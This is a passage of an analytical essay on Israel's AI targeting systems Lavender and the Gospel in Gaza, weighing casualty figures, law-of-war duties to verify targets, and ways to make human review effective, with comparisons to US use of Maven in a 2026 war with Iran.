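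The month that followed is better evidence for Ben Daniel's view. +972's sources said that the air force, attacking 100 to 200 targets a day, ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it attacked at least twice as many targets a day for five weeks.

### The same rules without the software

According to Abraham's sources, the army first decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, then found that it needed automation because the old way of confirming a target took too long to use on tens of thousands of men.

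Without AI tools, the Israeli army could hardly have found thousands of low-ranking men and noticed when each of them came home, because analysts would have had to work through the files one by one. Tal Mimran estimated that 20 officers used to produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. At that rate, the army would have needed roughly 26,000 to 51,000 officers to produce 15,000 targets in 35 days. The true number would be much smaller, since fighting exposes targets, and in 2014 the army attacked more than 100 a day without these tools.

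But the army could have found other things to bomb. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, a summary of testimony that Haaretz published in October 2026, quotes a veteran who saw untrained reservists join the targeting directorate and look for "the small fry". They marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. People can do that by hand, quickly and badly, if the rules allow it. High-rises are even easier to find. One former intelligence official told +972 Magazine that every building in Gaza has something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wants to make a high-rise a target can do so.

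Israel also bombed family homes before Lavender and the Gospel existed. In the 2014 war, 606 of the people killed belonged to families whose homes Israel had bombed, and they made up about a quarter of all civilian deaths.

Some defenders of the tools think the war would have been worse without them. Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises an opinion piece by Amy Neustein for Israel National News, in which she argues that Israel had far less time than the Americans did in Afghanistan. Hamas held more than 240 hostages, and Israel's allies wanted a short war. If the army had relied on human checks alone, she writes, it might have turned to less precise methods. Netanyahu's reported demand to bring down buildings makes that believable. But the army could also have attacked fewer junior militants, so this is a defence of the software only if the scale of the bombing was already settled.

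With the same rules but no software, the first days would probably have been much the same. Over the following weeks, the air force would probably have struck far fewer junior militants in their homes, but it is hard to tell how much other bombing would have replaced those strikes.

### The software under the earlier rules

Before the war, the army's files on houses already included an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. An order such as "Collateral Damage 5" allowed officers to attack any target with an estimate of five or less. A security official who worked on earlier operations told +972 Magazine that the army did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members in his time. Even when the estimate was five, the army approved a strike only if a senior commander lived in the house.

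Under those rules, Lavender could still have listed 37,000 people, but the army would have had little use for most of the list. Analysts might have used it to find commanders or to decide whom to investigate. Some civilians would have died because the program misidentified them as militants, but there would have been no mass bombing of junior militants' homes.

Part of this test happened during the war. The limit fell from 15 civilians to five while the software stayed the same, and B.'s team then found it very hard to attack. This is one officer's memory, but it is the best evidence for Omand's view.

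But the earlier rules might not have lasted once the software existed. In a passage of The Washington Post's investigation quoted on Slashdot, people familiar with the army's practices say it accepted many more civilian deaths than before. Some of them argue that automation enabled this by making low-level targets easy to produce. An army gains little from permission to kill 15 civilians along with each junior militant if it can't find junior militants. The home-tracking programs probably had a similar effect, since they made the family house the most convenient place to attack.

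Some of the rules are also settings in the software. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, point out that everyone above Lavender's cut-off score becomes a target. A commander can therefore change a rule by lowering the cut-off, without issuing a new order about civilians.

The IDF's claim about precision also depends on how many strikes people order. Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في حرب الإبادة* (2026) describes an Open University of Israel study co-written by the sociologist Yagil Levy. In the study's hypothetical example, a tool cuts the error rate by 90 per cent, but the number of targets and attacks grows 300-fold, so wrong identifications rise 30-fold.

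The arithmetic is right, but 300 is far above the real increase in strikes. It is closer to the increase in target production implied by Kochavi's figures, which, as *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes, compare production rates and not air strikes. The daily number of targets attacked was about four times as high in 2023 as in 2014. If the tools removed 90 per cent of mistakes, there would have been 60 per cent fewer wrong identifications a day, even at the faster pace. Nobody outside the army can say whether they did, since the IDF has not published error rates for either war.

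### When the man in the house is the right man

In 2002 the air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, who led Hamas's military wing. It killed him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, 11 of them children. The air force had identified its target correctly. After a public outcry, the army used a quarter-ton bomb the next year against a meeting of Hamas leaders, to protect the other people in the building, and the leaders escaped. In both strikes, which +972 Magazine describes, the choice of bomb mattered more than any check of identity. The second also shows that using a smaller bomb can make a strike less effective.

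The strike on Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 was much larger. According to Common Dreams' summary, the army knew that the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari was in a tunnel there, but not which building he was under. It decided to destroy several occupied buildings and did not order an evacuation, which might have let him escape. Planners expected to kill or wound about 100 people. One veteran said the army later put the death toll at around 250. A better casualty estimate or better intelligence about the tunnel might have changed the decision, but Biari's identity was already known.

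An identity check can do little under such rules, as a simplified example shows. Suppose Lavender marks 100 men, ten of them wrongly, and each is at home with ten civilians, as in A.'s calculation. In the table, a strike is assumed to kill everyone in the house.

| What the army does | Militants killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes all 100 houses | 90 | 1,010 |
| Catches all ten mistakes and strikes the other 90 houses | 90 | 900 |
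| Catches all ten mistakes and strikes ten militants' houses instead | 100 | 1,000 |
| Keeps the mistakes but allows at most five civilian deaths in each strike | 0 | 0 |

A perfect identity check saves 110 civilians, about 11 per cent of those who would otherwise have died. If the army replaces the rejected names with real militants from the list, the check saves only ten. C. described this kind of replacement, saying that when something stopped an attack, officers moved straight on to the next target because "you have another 36,000 waiting".

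The limit of five saves every civilian in the example but leaves 90 militants alive, some of whom may later kill people. The army could still try to attack them away from their families. That is harder than waiting for an alert that a man has come home, but it would have made a careful reviewer's work much more valuable.

### What the casualty totals can show

Deaths per target are a crude way to compare the campaigns. MERIP gives 2,205 Palestinian deaths for 2014. Israeli estimates give 264 for 2021, and UN data give 11,078 by 11 November 2023.

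| Campaign | Tools and rules | Deaths per target attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Before the Gospel, stricter limits | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| May 2021 | The Gospel in use, stricter limits | 0.18 |
| First five weeks of the 2023 war | The Gospel and Lavender in use, looser limits | 0.74 |

Deaths per target were lower in 2021, the first campaign with the Gospel, than in 2014, and rose about fourfold in 2023, when the army used it under looser rules. This pattern supports Omand and is hard to reconcile with the idea that better analysis was the main influence on civilian harm in 2023. But most of the 2021 targets didn't come from the Gospel, and the totals for 2014 and 2023 include people killed by shelling and ground fighting, while there was no ground invasion in 2021. By 2023 the air force had also stopped firing small warning strikes at roofs before attacking "where there is an enemy", as Tishler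 put it.

The totals also show that the number of strikes explains only part of the rise in deaths. About seven times as many people died each day in the first five weeks of the 2023 war as in 2014. The air force attacked roughly four times as many targets a day, and roughly twice as many people died per target. The decision to attack militants of every rank added targets, and the tracking programs raised the deaths per target by leading the air force to houses full of people, so the first increase can't be blamed only on the software, or the second only on the rules.

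The share of militants among the dead is no easier to interpret. MERIP counts 722 militants among the dead of 2014, about a third. In late November 2023, the Israeli army estimated that it had killed 1,000 to 3,000 militants, or about 7 to 20 per cent of the roughly 14,800 dead at that point. Some dead militants were probably still under rubble or in tunnels. Even if the figures were exact, a low share could mean that software such as Lavender mistook civilians for militants or that the army hit real militants with family or neighbours around them, since both would add civilians to the death toll.

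Attributing the whole death toll to these programs would be a larger mistake. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials reportedly accept a figure of around 70,000. About 15,000 of these deaths came in the first six weeks, when the insiders say the army relied most on Lavender. Nearly four fifths came later, many of them after the army had, according to the insiders, stopped mass-producing junior targets.

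## What checking does the law of war require?

An army sets its own limits on civilian deaths and procedures for checking targets, but both must comply with international law. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The text is in the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

| Subject | Articles | What an attacker must do |
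|---|---|---|
| Verification | 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective |
| Doubt | 50(1) and 52(3) | Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house, is not in military use |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage |
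| Cancellation | 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive |

Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to the treaty, but both must still follow customary law, the rules that states observe because they believe the law requires them to. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the treaty's rules on fighting have parallels in customary law, including for wars against armed groups. Neuman (2017), in *Considering the Principle of Precautions*, agrees that custom requires some precautions before an attack but adds that states disagree about their exact scope. Neuman, a former head of the IDF's international law department, was giving his personal views. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, writes that the duty to verify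 targets is likely to be part of custom.

The presumption of civilian status is more contested. The United States long denied that customary law included this presumption, and only in July 2023 changed its law of war manual to require commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Israel could argue that the treaty's wording on doubt doesn't bind it, but it would still have to verify its targets.

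None of these articles sets a minimum time for a check or explicitly requires a human reviewer. The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". One could argue that the law requires only a particular analysis, which a machine might one day do as well as a person. The ICRC takes the opposite view. The dispute matters little for Gaza, because the IDF's own procedure requires a human analyst.

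### When is a check feasible?

Neuman gives the widely accepted definition of "feasible" as what is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military needs. As Wolf points out, this makes the duty to verify unusual. An army may never deliberately attack civilians, however useful that would be, but it may skip a check if the military disadvantage would be too great. The check might cause it to lose the target, put its troops in more danger, or leave analysts less time for other work. In Wolf's view, an army must carry out a check when the benefit to civilians outweighs these disadvantages.

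The benefit of a precaution depends on how often the targeting is wrong. Wolf compares a system that is wrong about two marked people in ten with one that is wrong about one in a hundred. A precaution that halves the errors would remove 100 wrong names from every 1,000 in the first system but five in the second, so it would justify a much longer delay in the first. An army can't weigh the benefit against the delay without measuring the error rate, and Wolf considers this measurement the first possible precaution.

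Neuman writes that a commander should also check more when there is more doubt about a target, or when a wrong identification would put civilians at greater risk. Old intelligence may need rechecking too. A bunker that took years to build probably still has a military use months later, but a fighter who was in a house several days ago may have left. Neuman says a commander may skip a check if the delay would seriously endanger the attack, and may take into account that the army needs its drones elsewhere. But if he already has live surveillance of the target, he must use it.

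Most of these factors favoured checking carefully before striking junior militants at home. By B.'s account, Israeli intelligence knew little about such men. Their families were often in the house, and the strike could usually wait. The IDF's best argument is that troops also needed the drones and Arabic speakers that such checks would have used.

Wolf argues that the duty also begins well before a reviewer opens a file, because it covers every decision that could lead the army to attack a civilian by mistake. Those decisions include whether to use software, which features it looks for, where to set the cut-off score and how to locate the man afterwards. Otherwise, careless work at one stage could undo careful work at another. Wolf gives the example of an army that correctly identifies a factory as a military objective, then bombs from so high that its pilots hit a similar-looking civilian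 factory. On this view, the officers who chose Lavender's cut-off also had a duty to verify.

Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software should produce more false positives than people. He also quotes the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that an analyst could do the same task by hand, but usually more slowly and less comprehensively.

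The law may even require an army to use good software. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor concluded that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. Under that standard, an officer who skipped a quick search that would have revealed a mistake might have broken the law.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, Mimran and Dahan (2024) defend the IDF's process. According to Elliott's summary, they describe the tools as a very preliminary step, after which lawyers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations more carefully. Mimran adds that these reviewers sometimes send a target back. If that happened routinely, the software could well have helped the army comply with the law, but he gives no rejection rate.

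### Does "feasible" shrink when an army produces too many targets to check?

An army that finds 400 targets a day but has only enough analysts to check 100 might argue that it can't feasibly check them all. Brian Cox, the former military lawyer who criticised Elliott, makes a similar argument about legal review. He says having a lawyer review every file is best practice when staffing allows but not a legal requirement, and that the war in Gaza was much larger in scale than the operations he worked on in Afghanistan. But Cox also recalls that his own reviews several times prevented strikes that would have killed civilians, which is a good reason for an army to keep such reviews if it can.

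Elliott tried to estimate how much time the lawyers had to review each target. Mimran had said that a maximum of 50 lawyers was a "close" estimate for the command responsible for Gaza, and Elliott guessed that about ten were reviewing targets at any one time in the first week. By his count, the IDF struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, which would have left each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. The lower count of 2,687 targets in five days would have left about 27 minutes. Either might be enough time to review a known rocket launcher, but probably not a block of flats where someone has to work out who is home.

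Military lawyers outside Israel also worry about scale. Modirzadeh (2025) studied planning documents and spoke to military legal advisers from the United States and its allies, who are preparing for a large war against an enemy such as China. These advisers see a mismatch between what people now expect of the law and what armies could do in such a war. They want to keep the law, but on terms they consider "credible and feasible" in a fight for national survival. Israel could make the same argument about the weeks after 7 October.

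The problem with this argument is that the attacker largely decides how many targets to attack and how soon. Neuman expects more of commanders who attack pre-planned targets than of those who face an immediate threat. Elliott points out that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October, so rockets were the main urgent threat. He doubts that all the targets were active launch sites.

Waiting has military disadvantages, and Wolf explicitly includes processing fewer targets among them. But a longer list doesn't reduce the benefit of checking each name. If half an hour of listening to calls could spare a family, it is as worthwhile for the ten-thousandth name as for the first. A shortage of reviewers is therefore a reason to postpone strikes or train more reviewers, and it excuses an unchecked strike only when delay would do serious military harm. The word "feasible" doesn't require this reading,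 but the alternative would let an army reduce its legal duties by buying faster software.

The committee on the Yugoslavia bombing also wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. A system that proposes far more targets than anyone can evaluate hardly meets that requirement.

### How much certainty does an attacker need?

Neuman says that the law never requires absolute certainty that a target is lawful. If the rule on doubt meant any doubt at all, armies could attack almost nobody. He says a reasonable commander needs "reasonable certainty, or reasonable grounds to believe" that the target is lawful, but he doesn't give a percentage. The two phrases may not mean the same thing, because an officer could have reasonable grounds to believe that a man is a militant and still be far from certain.

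Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold for when an attacker is "certain enough", arguing that it doesn't reflect how armies choose targets. A flexible standard makes sense in extreme cases. If a man seems to be aiming a mortar at a commander's troops, the commander might reasonably fire on evidence that would be much too weak to justify bombing the same man at home with his children. But a flexible standard also makes it easier to excuse a weak check afterward.

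*The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* focuses on how an army becomes certain, and argues that a reasonable decision requires a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods behind an intelligence assessment. An officer who hears that Lavender is right 90 per cent of the time doesn't know how certain to be unless he also knows what the checkers counted as correct.

Human Rights Watch objects that suspicion scores create a presumption that people are military targets, whereas the law presumes that they are civilians. This is a fair criticism of any unit that treated a Lavender listing as enough for a strike, but not of one that investigated the listed man first.

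Doubt about the target also affects proportionality. The table compares the 10 per cent error rate with the hypothetical 40 per cent rate for names below the original cut-off, assuming that a strike on a house kills the marked man and ten civilians living with him.

| Chance that the man is a militant | Average militants killed per strike | Average civilians killed per strike | Civilians killed per militant |
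|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 10.1 | about 11 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 10.4 | about 17 |

A planner who assumes that every marked man is a militant would expect ten civilian deaths per militant in both cases. That estimate becomes less accurate as the score falls.

### Can a fixed allowance replace an assessment of each strike?

The proportionality rule requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but a fixed limit, such as the 15 or 20 deaths that insiders reported, accounts only for the harm. One junior militant may be about to fire a rocket at a town while another of the same rank guards an empty warehouse. Killing the first brings a much greater advantage, so the same number of civilian deaths could be acceptable in his case and excessive in the other.

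Deciding in advance how much the death of a junior militant is worth does not meet the treaty's requirement of a "concrete and direct" advantage, because an average for everyone of a certain rank is neither concrete nor direct. A defender of allowances could say that commanders made the comparison when they set that value, and that a common standard would stop a grieving officer from inventing his own. A ceiling is easier to defend if it only determines which commander must approve a strike and that commander still judges each strike individually, as the IDF says its procedures require.

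Neuman argues that planners must first choose the weapon, the timing and other precautions, because they can't know what harm to expect until they have. If the army could attack a man alone on the road the next morning, it couldn't justify killing ten of his relatives that night just because ten is below the limit. Wolf writes that the reported choice to attack men at home "would appear to maximise the collateral damage", which may breach the separate duty to minimise it. Neuman allows commanders more freedom in choosing weapons, because he accepts that they may save guided bombs for later in a long war.

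### Does judging strikes one by one miss the total?

If a thousand strikes each kill ten civilians, 10,000 civilians die. Each commander may have weighed ten deaths against one militant, but nobody has to weigh the total against what the campaign achieved.

There are good reasons to judge strikes separately. An officer who approves one strike can't know how the rest of the war will go, and a terrible strike could go unnoticed in a total that includes many careful ones. But several states declared when they joined the treaty that they would measure the advantage of an attack as a whole, not only of its isolated parts. Planners who count the gains across a larger operation should also count the deaths across it.

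Other rules partly fill this gap. Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and Neuman notes that it seems to apply to all military operations, not only to individual attacks. Wolf takes a more demanding view, that the duty to verify covers the choice of method. A reviewer with one file faces a one-in-ten chance of a mistake, but an officer who approves Lavender's whole list for general use can expect thousands of mistakes. On this view, that officer has to consider whether a better method is feasible for the whole list.

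### Applying the rules to each account

If B. really checked only whether a junior suspect was male, the army very probably breached its duty to verify. Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that such a check can't comply with the principle of distinction "under any circumstances". That goes slightly too far, because a quick check of a man's voice might be enough if other analysts had already confirmed who he was and what he did. B. didn't describe any such confirmation for the junior suspects he approved.

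Some other Israeli units required confirmation from a man's own words. This also counts against B.'s check, because it shows that a better check was practicable for at least part of the army. The IDF could reply that B.'s unit had fewer Arabic speakers or less time. It could also point to the early sample check, which was the kind of measurement Wolf recommends. But the list's average accuracy doesn't excuse skipping an easy check of each man.

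If the army failed to verify a target, it would have breached its duty even if the person it struck was a militant.

If analysts independently examined each suggestion before an officer approved it, as the IDF says, the identification of targets probably complied with the law. The duty is to make a reasonable effort, so killing the wrong people doesn't by itself prove a breach. But it could still have been unlawful to bomb men at home, or to rely on a phone to find them. Human Rights Watch says that neither cell-tower nor GPS data alone is accurate enough to locate a phone for a precision attack.

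It also wouldn't excuse a strike on a house hours after anyone last confirmed that the target was there. The duty to cancel applies when a mistake "becomes apparent", and a mistake is unlikely to become apparent to officers who have stopped checking. Neuman treats precautions as a continuing duty that usually lasts until the attack, so the army had to check again if that was feasible.

Practices varied between units, so no one legal verdict can cover every strike. Investigators would need to establish what the people responsible for each strike knew and what else they could have checked.

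### Who answers for a wrong approval?

Israel is responsible for violations by its armed forces, even if nobody can identify the officer at fault. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, analyzes military AI in terms of state responsibility and accepts that some of these technologies may make it harder to hold individuals responsible.

Neuman places the duty to take precautions on any individual with the authority and practical ability to take them. He sees no reason to limit it to commanders of battalions and above, as Switzerland did when it joined the treaty. His test could include an analyst such as B., the superiors who told him what to check, and the commander who ordered the strike. If the commander had no reason to know how little B. had checked, the commander may have acted reasonably, and more of the responsibility would lie with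 whoever designed the process.

Criminal guilt is harder to establish. The statute of the International Criminal Court doesn't list failure to verify a target as a crime in itself. Prosecutors would generally have to prove that someone intentionally attacked civilians, or launched an attack knowing that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. An officer who honestly believed Lavender's output would have a defence. Lawyers disagree about whether knowingly risking a mistake is enough for guilt. Commanders can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act.

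The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister, on 21 November 2024. The warrants were still secret in March 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's *Conditionality and the ICC’s Gallant “Starvation as a Method of Warfare” Charge* (2025). The starvation charge the paper discusses doesn't depend on how analysts checked targets. A UN commission has concluded that Israel is committing genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies, but that conclusion concerns the conduct of the war as a whole.

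In November 2024 the UN special committee that investigates Israeli practices in the occupied territories reported that the Israeli military had used AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight. It concluded that this, combined with the use of heavy bombs, showed disregard for the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. The committee is not a court, and it could not check this conclusion against the IDF's review records because Israel doesn't cooperate with it.

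## What would make human review effective?

The law requires attackers to make feasible checks but doesn't describe a good one. Armies could borrow methods from hospitals and airports, which also need people to notice rare mistakes in long queues of similar cases. No army is known to have published a trial of these methods in a targeting unit, so most of the evidence comes from easier jobs.

### Fewer files and more readers

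Limiting how many recommendations each reviewer handles in a day would address the hurry that many insiders described. American laboratories already have such a limit for cervical smears. After newspapers reported in the 1980s that overworked technicians were missing cancers, federal rules capped each technician at 100 slides in 24 hours and barred laboratories from using the cap as a performance target. If an army allowed half an hour for each recommendation, a reviewer could handle 20 in a ten-hour day, and the software could block any more that day.

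To give reviewers more time, the army would have to add staff or carry out fewer strikes. Reviewers might still not use the time well. In the experiments on rare objects, slowing people down did not make them more accurate.

A second reader can catch what the first one missed. In England, two people read each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel can settle disagreements. In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied a year of this screening, covering about 800,000 women. The first reader missed about 9 per cent of the cancers found, and the second reader caught them. Settling the disagreements also reduced false alarms. The first readers wanted to call back 4.8 per cent of the women, but the centres called back 4.1 per cent.

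When unsure, a radiologist can order another test, and an analyst should hold back the strike. The table applies three rules to the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Each reviewer approves 95 per cent of the good recommendations and 20 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Rule | Wrong targets approved | Good targets lost | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20 | 45 | 1,000 |
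| Two reviewers must both approve | 4 | about 88 | 2,000 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | about 10 | about 7 | about 2,120 |

The third reviewer recovers most of the valid targets but lets six more wrong ones through. That may be a reasonable trade-off for rocket launchers in open country. For family homes, the army should probably require both of the first two reviewers to approve.

These results depend on the reviewers making independent mistakes, so the second reviewer must not see the first's answer and should preferably use different sources. An army that can't double its reviewing staff could reserve second reviews for homes, crowded buildings and people with low scores.

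### Showing how old the evidence is

A good target file would show each piece of evidence, its collection date, and whether any two pieces come from the same record. This would help reviewers catch outdated information and evidence that the software has counted twice. It would require careful record-keeping but little reviewing time. However, intelligence agencies may refuse to show reviewers their most secret sources.

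A strike in Iran suggests how much the age of intelligence can matter. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guards base. Iran says at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the school was on an American target list. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes reports that the intelligence was out of date. Members of Congress asked whether a person had verified the target, and officials had not answered by 24 March.

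The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says it is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike. But an outdated record can cause errors whether a program or a person relies on it. If the reports are right, a clear date on the file might have prompted someone to check a newer satellite image.

A date on a screen is also easy to ignore. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had the mammogram in front of them and still followed wrong advice. Software that blocked approval once an important fact passed a certain age would be safer. The limit might be a few days for who lives in a house and much longer for the location of a bunker.

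### Testing the reviewers

Airports measure baggage screeners' attention with software that sometimes adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener must report it, and then learns whether a reported threat was real or planted, or that they missed one. Supervisors can see how many planted threats each screener catches, and screeners see threats often enough to keep expecting them.

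An army could plant files with known mistakes in the same way, which would also give reviewers the feedback that officers using Lavender seldom had. If one file in twenty were planted, reviewers would have about 5 per cent more work, and the army would run some risk of mistakenly bombing a house from a planted file.

Planted threats haven't made airport screening reliable. American airports were already using them in 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. The tests covered body searches as well as X-rays, so they don't isolate the effect of planted images. But they suggest that staff can do well on planted threats and still miss others. In a targeting unit, someone would have to plant the mistakes that matter most, such as a recommendation to target a man based on a phone he has given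 to his brother.

Tracking rejection rates takes less work than using fake files. If the army assigns files at random, its reviewers should reject roughly similar shares. Suppose most of them reject about 10 per cent. A reviewer with the same standards would have about a one-in-eight chance of rejecting none of 20 files, but only a one-in-200 chance of rejecting none of 50. A supervisor who sees 50 approvals in a row should check that reviewer's work.

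The rejection rate should prompt questions but must not become a quota, or reviewers will reject a few random names to look careful. Supervisors also can't expect honest rejections if they demand more targets every evening. If superiors judged units by the planted mistakes they caught as well as the targets they produced, an analyst who spent an hour finding a wrong address would get some credit for it.

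### One more look before the strike

A fresh check just before the attack addresses a different failure. A correctly identified target may have left by the next day, and another family may have moved in. Someone has to confirm where he is and who is with him, which can require a drone or an Arabic speaker at the right time. The army will sometimes lose the target while it waits for either. But a later check might have saved the two women who died in the strike on the money changer.

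Surgeons make a similar last check. Before the first cut, the team pauses to confirm the patient, the operation and the part of the body. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients after eight hospitals introduced a checklist that included this pause. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found no significant fall in deaths across 101 hospitals after the province told them to use such checklists.

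A common explanation is that some staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. An order to confirm a target's location could fail in the same way if an officer only has to type "confirmed", so the form should require the time and source of the latest sighting.

### Logs and investigations

Logs help settle disputes about past strikes, and they may make reviewers more careful if reviewers know that an inspector from outside their chain of command can read them. The logs should include the software version and the name of anyone who overruled a reviewer. They cost little to keep compared with drones or analysts, but they don't prevent a bad strike by themselves.

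Investigating past strikes takes analysts away from finding new targets, and evidence from a bombed house is often poor. The army could limit the work by investigating a random sample. Engineers would then need to correct the records and labels behind each mistake, and test the updated system before reviewers used it. If investigators found that a phone had a new user but nobody corrected the database, the system could mark the same family again.

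Without internal records, outsiders can do little more than compare casualty totals. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. This is a reason to doubt general claims that such tools protect civilians. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the Pentagon launched Project Maven, so the increase doesn't show that the software caused the harm.

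### When is there too little time?

Commanders object that slower review lets targets escape and puts soldiers, civilians at home and hostages at risk. This is sometimes true, for example when a rocket crew is about to fire or kidnappers may move a hostage overnight.

Faster warnings have probably saved lives in Iran. Patricia Brennan, an American air force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that a senior general credited AI with cutting the time it takes to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. But warnings need much less checking than strikes do, because a false warning may only make a pilot turn away, while a mistaken strike may kill a family.

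Joseph Votel, who led American forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, makes a different argument for the software. He told Task & Purpose, in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, that his staff often left a lot of intelligence unused because they had too few analysts. A program that reads this material might find a real threat, or a report that clears an innocent man. It would also give analysts more time to check what it finds.

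Armies don't have to treat every target as equally urgent. A reasonable set of rules might look like this:

| Target | What may change during a delay | A reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| A rocket crew about to fire | The crew may fire within minutes | One officer looks at live images, and others review the decision afterwards |
| A senior commander who is rarely found | He may leave within hours | Two readers confirm his identity in advance, and someone checks his location and the people nearby before the strike |
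| A weapons store | Civilians may move in, but the weapons will often stay | Two readers examine it in advance, and someone checks for civilians before the strike |
| A low-ranking member at home | He may go out, but he will probably still be a member next week | Two readers examine his membership over several days, and someone confirms who is in the house before any strike |

The IDF could answer that low-ranking members were dangerous as a group, because its troops were about to fight thousands of them inside Gaza. That is a fair reason not to wait for months, but a weak one for not spending four hours checking a man whom the air force plans to bomb at home that night. Another reason to check carefully is that a hostage might be in the house.

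Under pressure, officers may start to call every strike urgent. To prevent this, an officer who skips a check by calling a strike urgent should have to record the threat and the time available. If officers skipped checks in nine strikes out of ten, an inspector would have good reason to doubt that those strikes were urgent.

Planners can also do much of the work before a war. A RUSI commentary argues that the decisive choices in Operation Midnight Hammer, the American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, were made years in advance, and contrasts this with the AI-accelerated campaign of 2026. Planning this far ahead suits fixed targets such as nuclear plants much better than it suits people, who move. The reports about Minab suggest that even fixed targets need to be checked again on the day of the strike.

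### American practice with Maven

The Pentagon's main policy on human judgement in the use of force is Directive 3000.09. As revised in 2023, it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it doesn't set rules for how an analyst should check a program's suggestion, or a minimum time for the check. A US-led political declaration from 2023 covers military AI more broadly and calls for training to reduce automation bias, but it is voluntary.

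The Maven Smart System combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence about enemy troops. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it can also assess the available weapons and give a commander options for a strike, a broader role than the IDF describes for the Gospel.

According to Brennan, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Israeli air force attacked about 430 a day in the first five weeks in Gaza, though the two militaries may count targets differently. At the American average, spending four hours reviewing each target would have required about 137 people working ten-hour days. The first day would have required 400, but staff had presumably prepared many of those targets before the war.

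The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. His statement is good evidence that AI supported the campaign at great speed, but it doesn't establish how many of those targets the software proposed or how carefully anyone checked them.

There is very little public evidence about the checks. American commanders say that people make the final decisions, and the Arms Control Association writes that officers "supposedly" review every target. The Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment on the system's performance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. If he meant searching for targets, the checks may have taken as long as before.

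Vision of Humanity, a website about peace and conflict, mentions a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and treats Cooper's remark as apparent confirmation that the military reached it. His remark doesn't confirm that. Each decision could also take longer than 3.6 seconds, since 100 officers sharing the work could each spend six minutes per decision. A tactical decision also need not be the approval of a target.

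In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the systems largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, adds that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. After thousands of strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. This outcome weakens the argument that a faster campaign justifies weaker checks, although a slower one might have gone even worse.

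### What states have agreed

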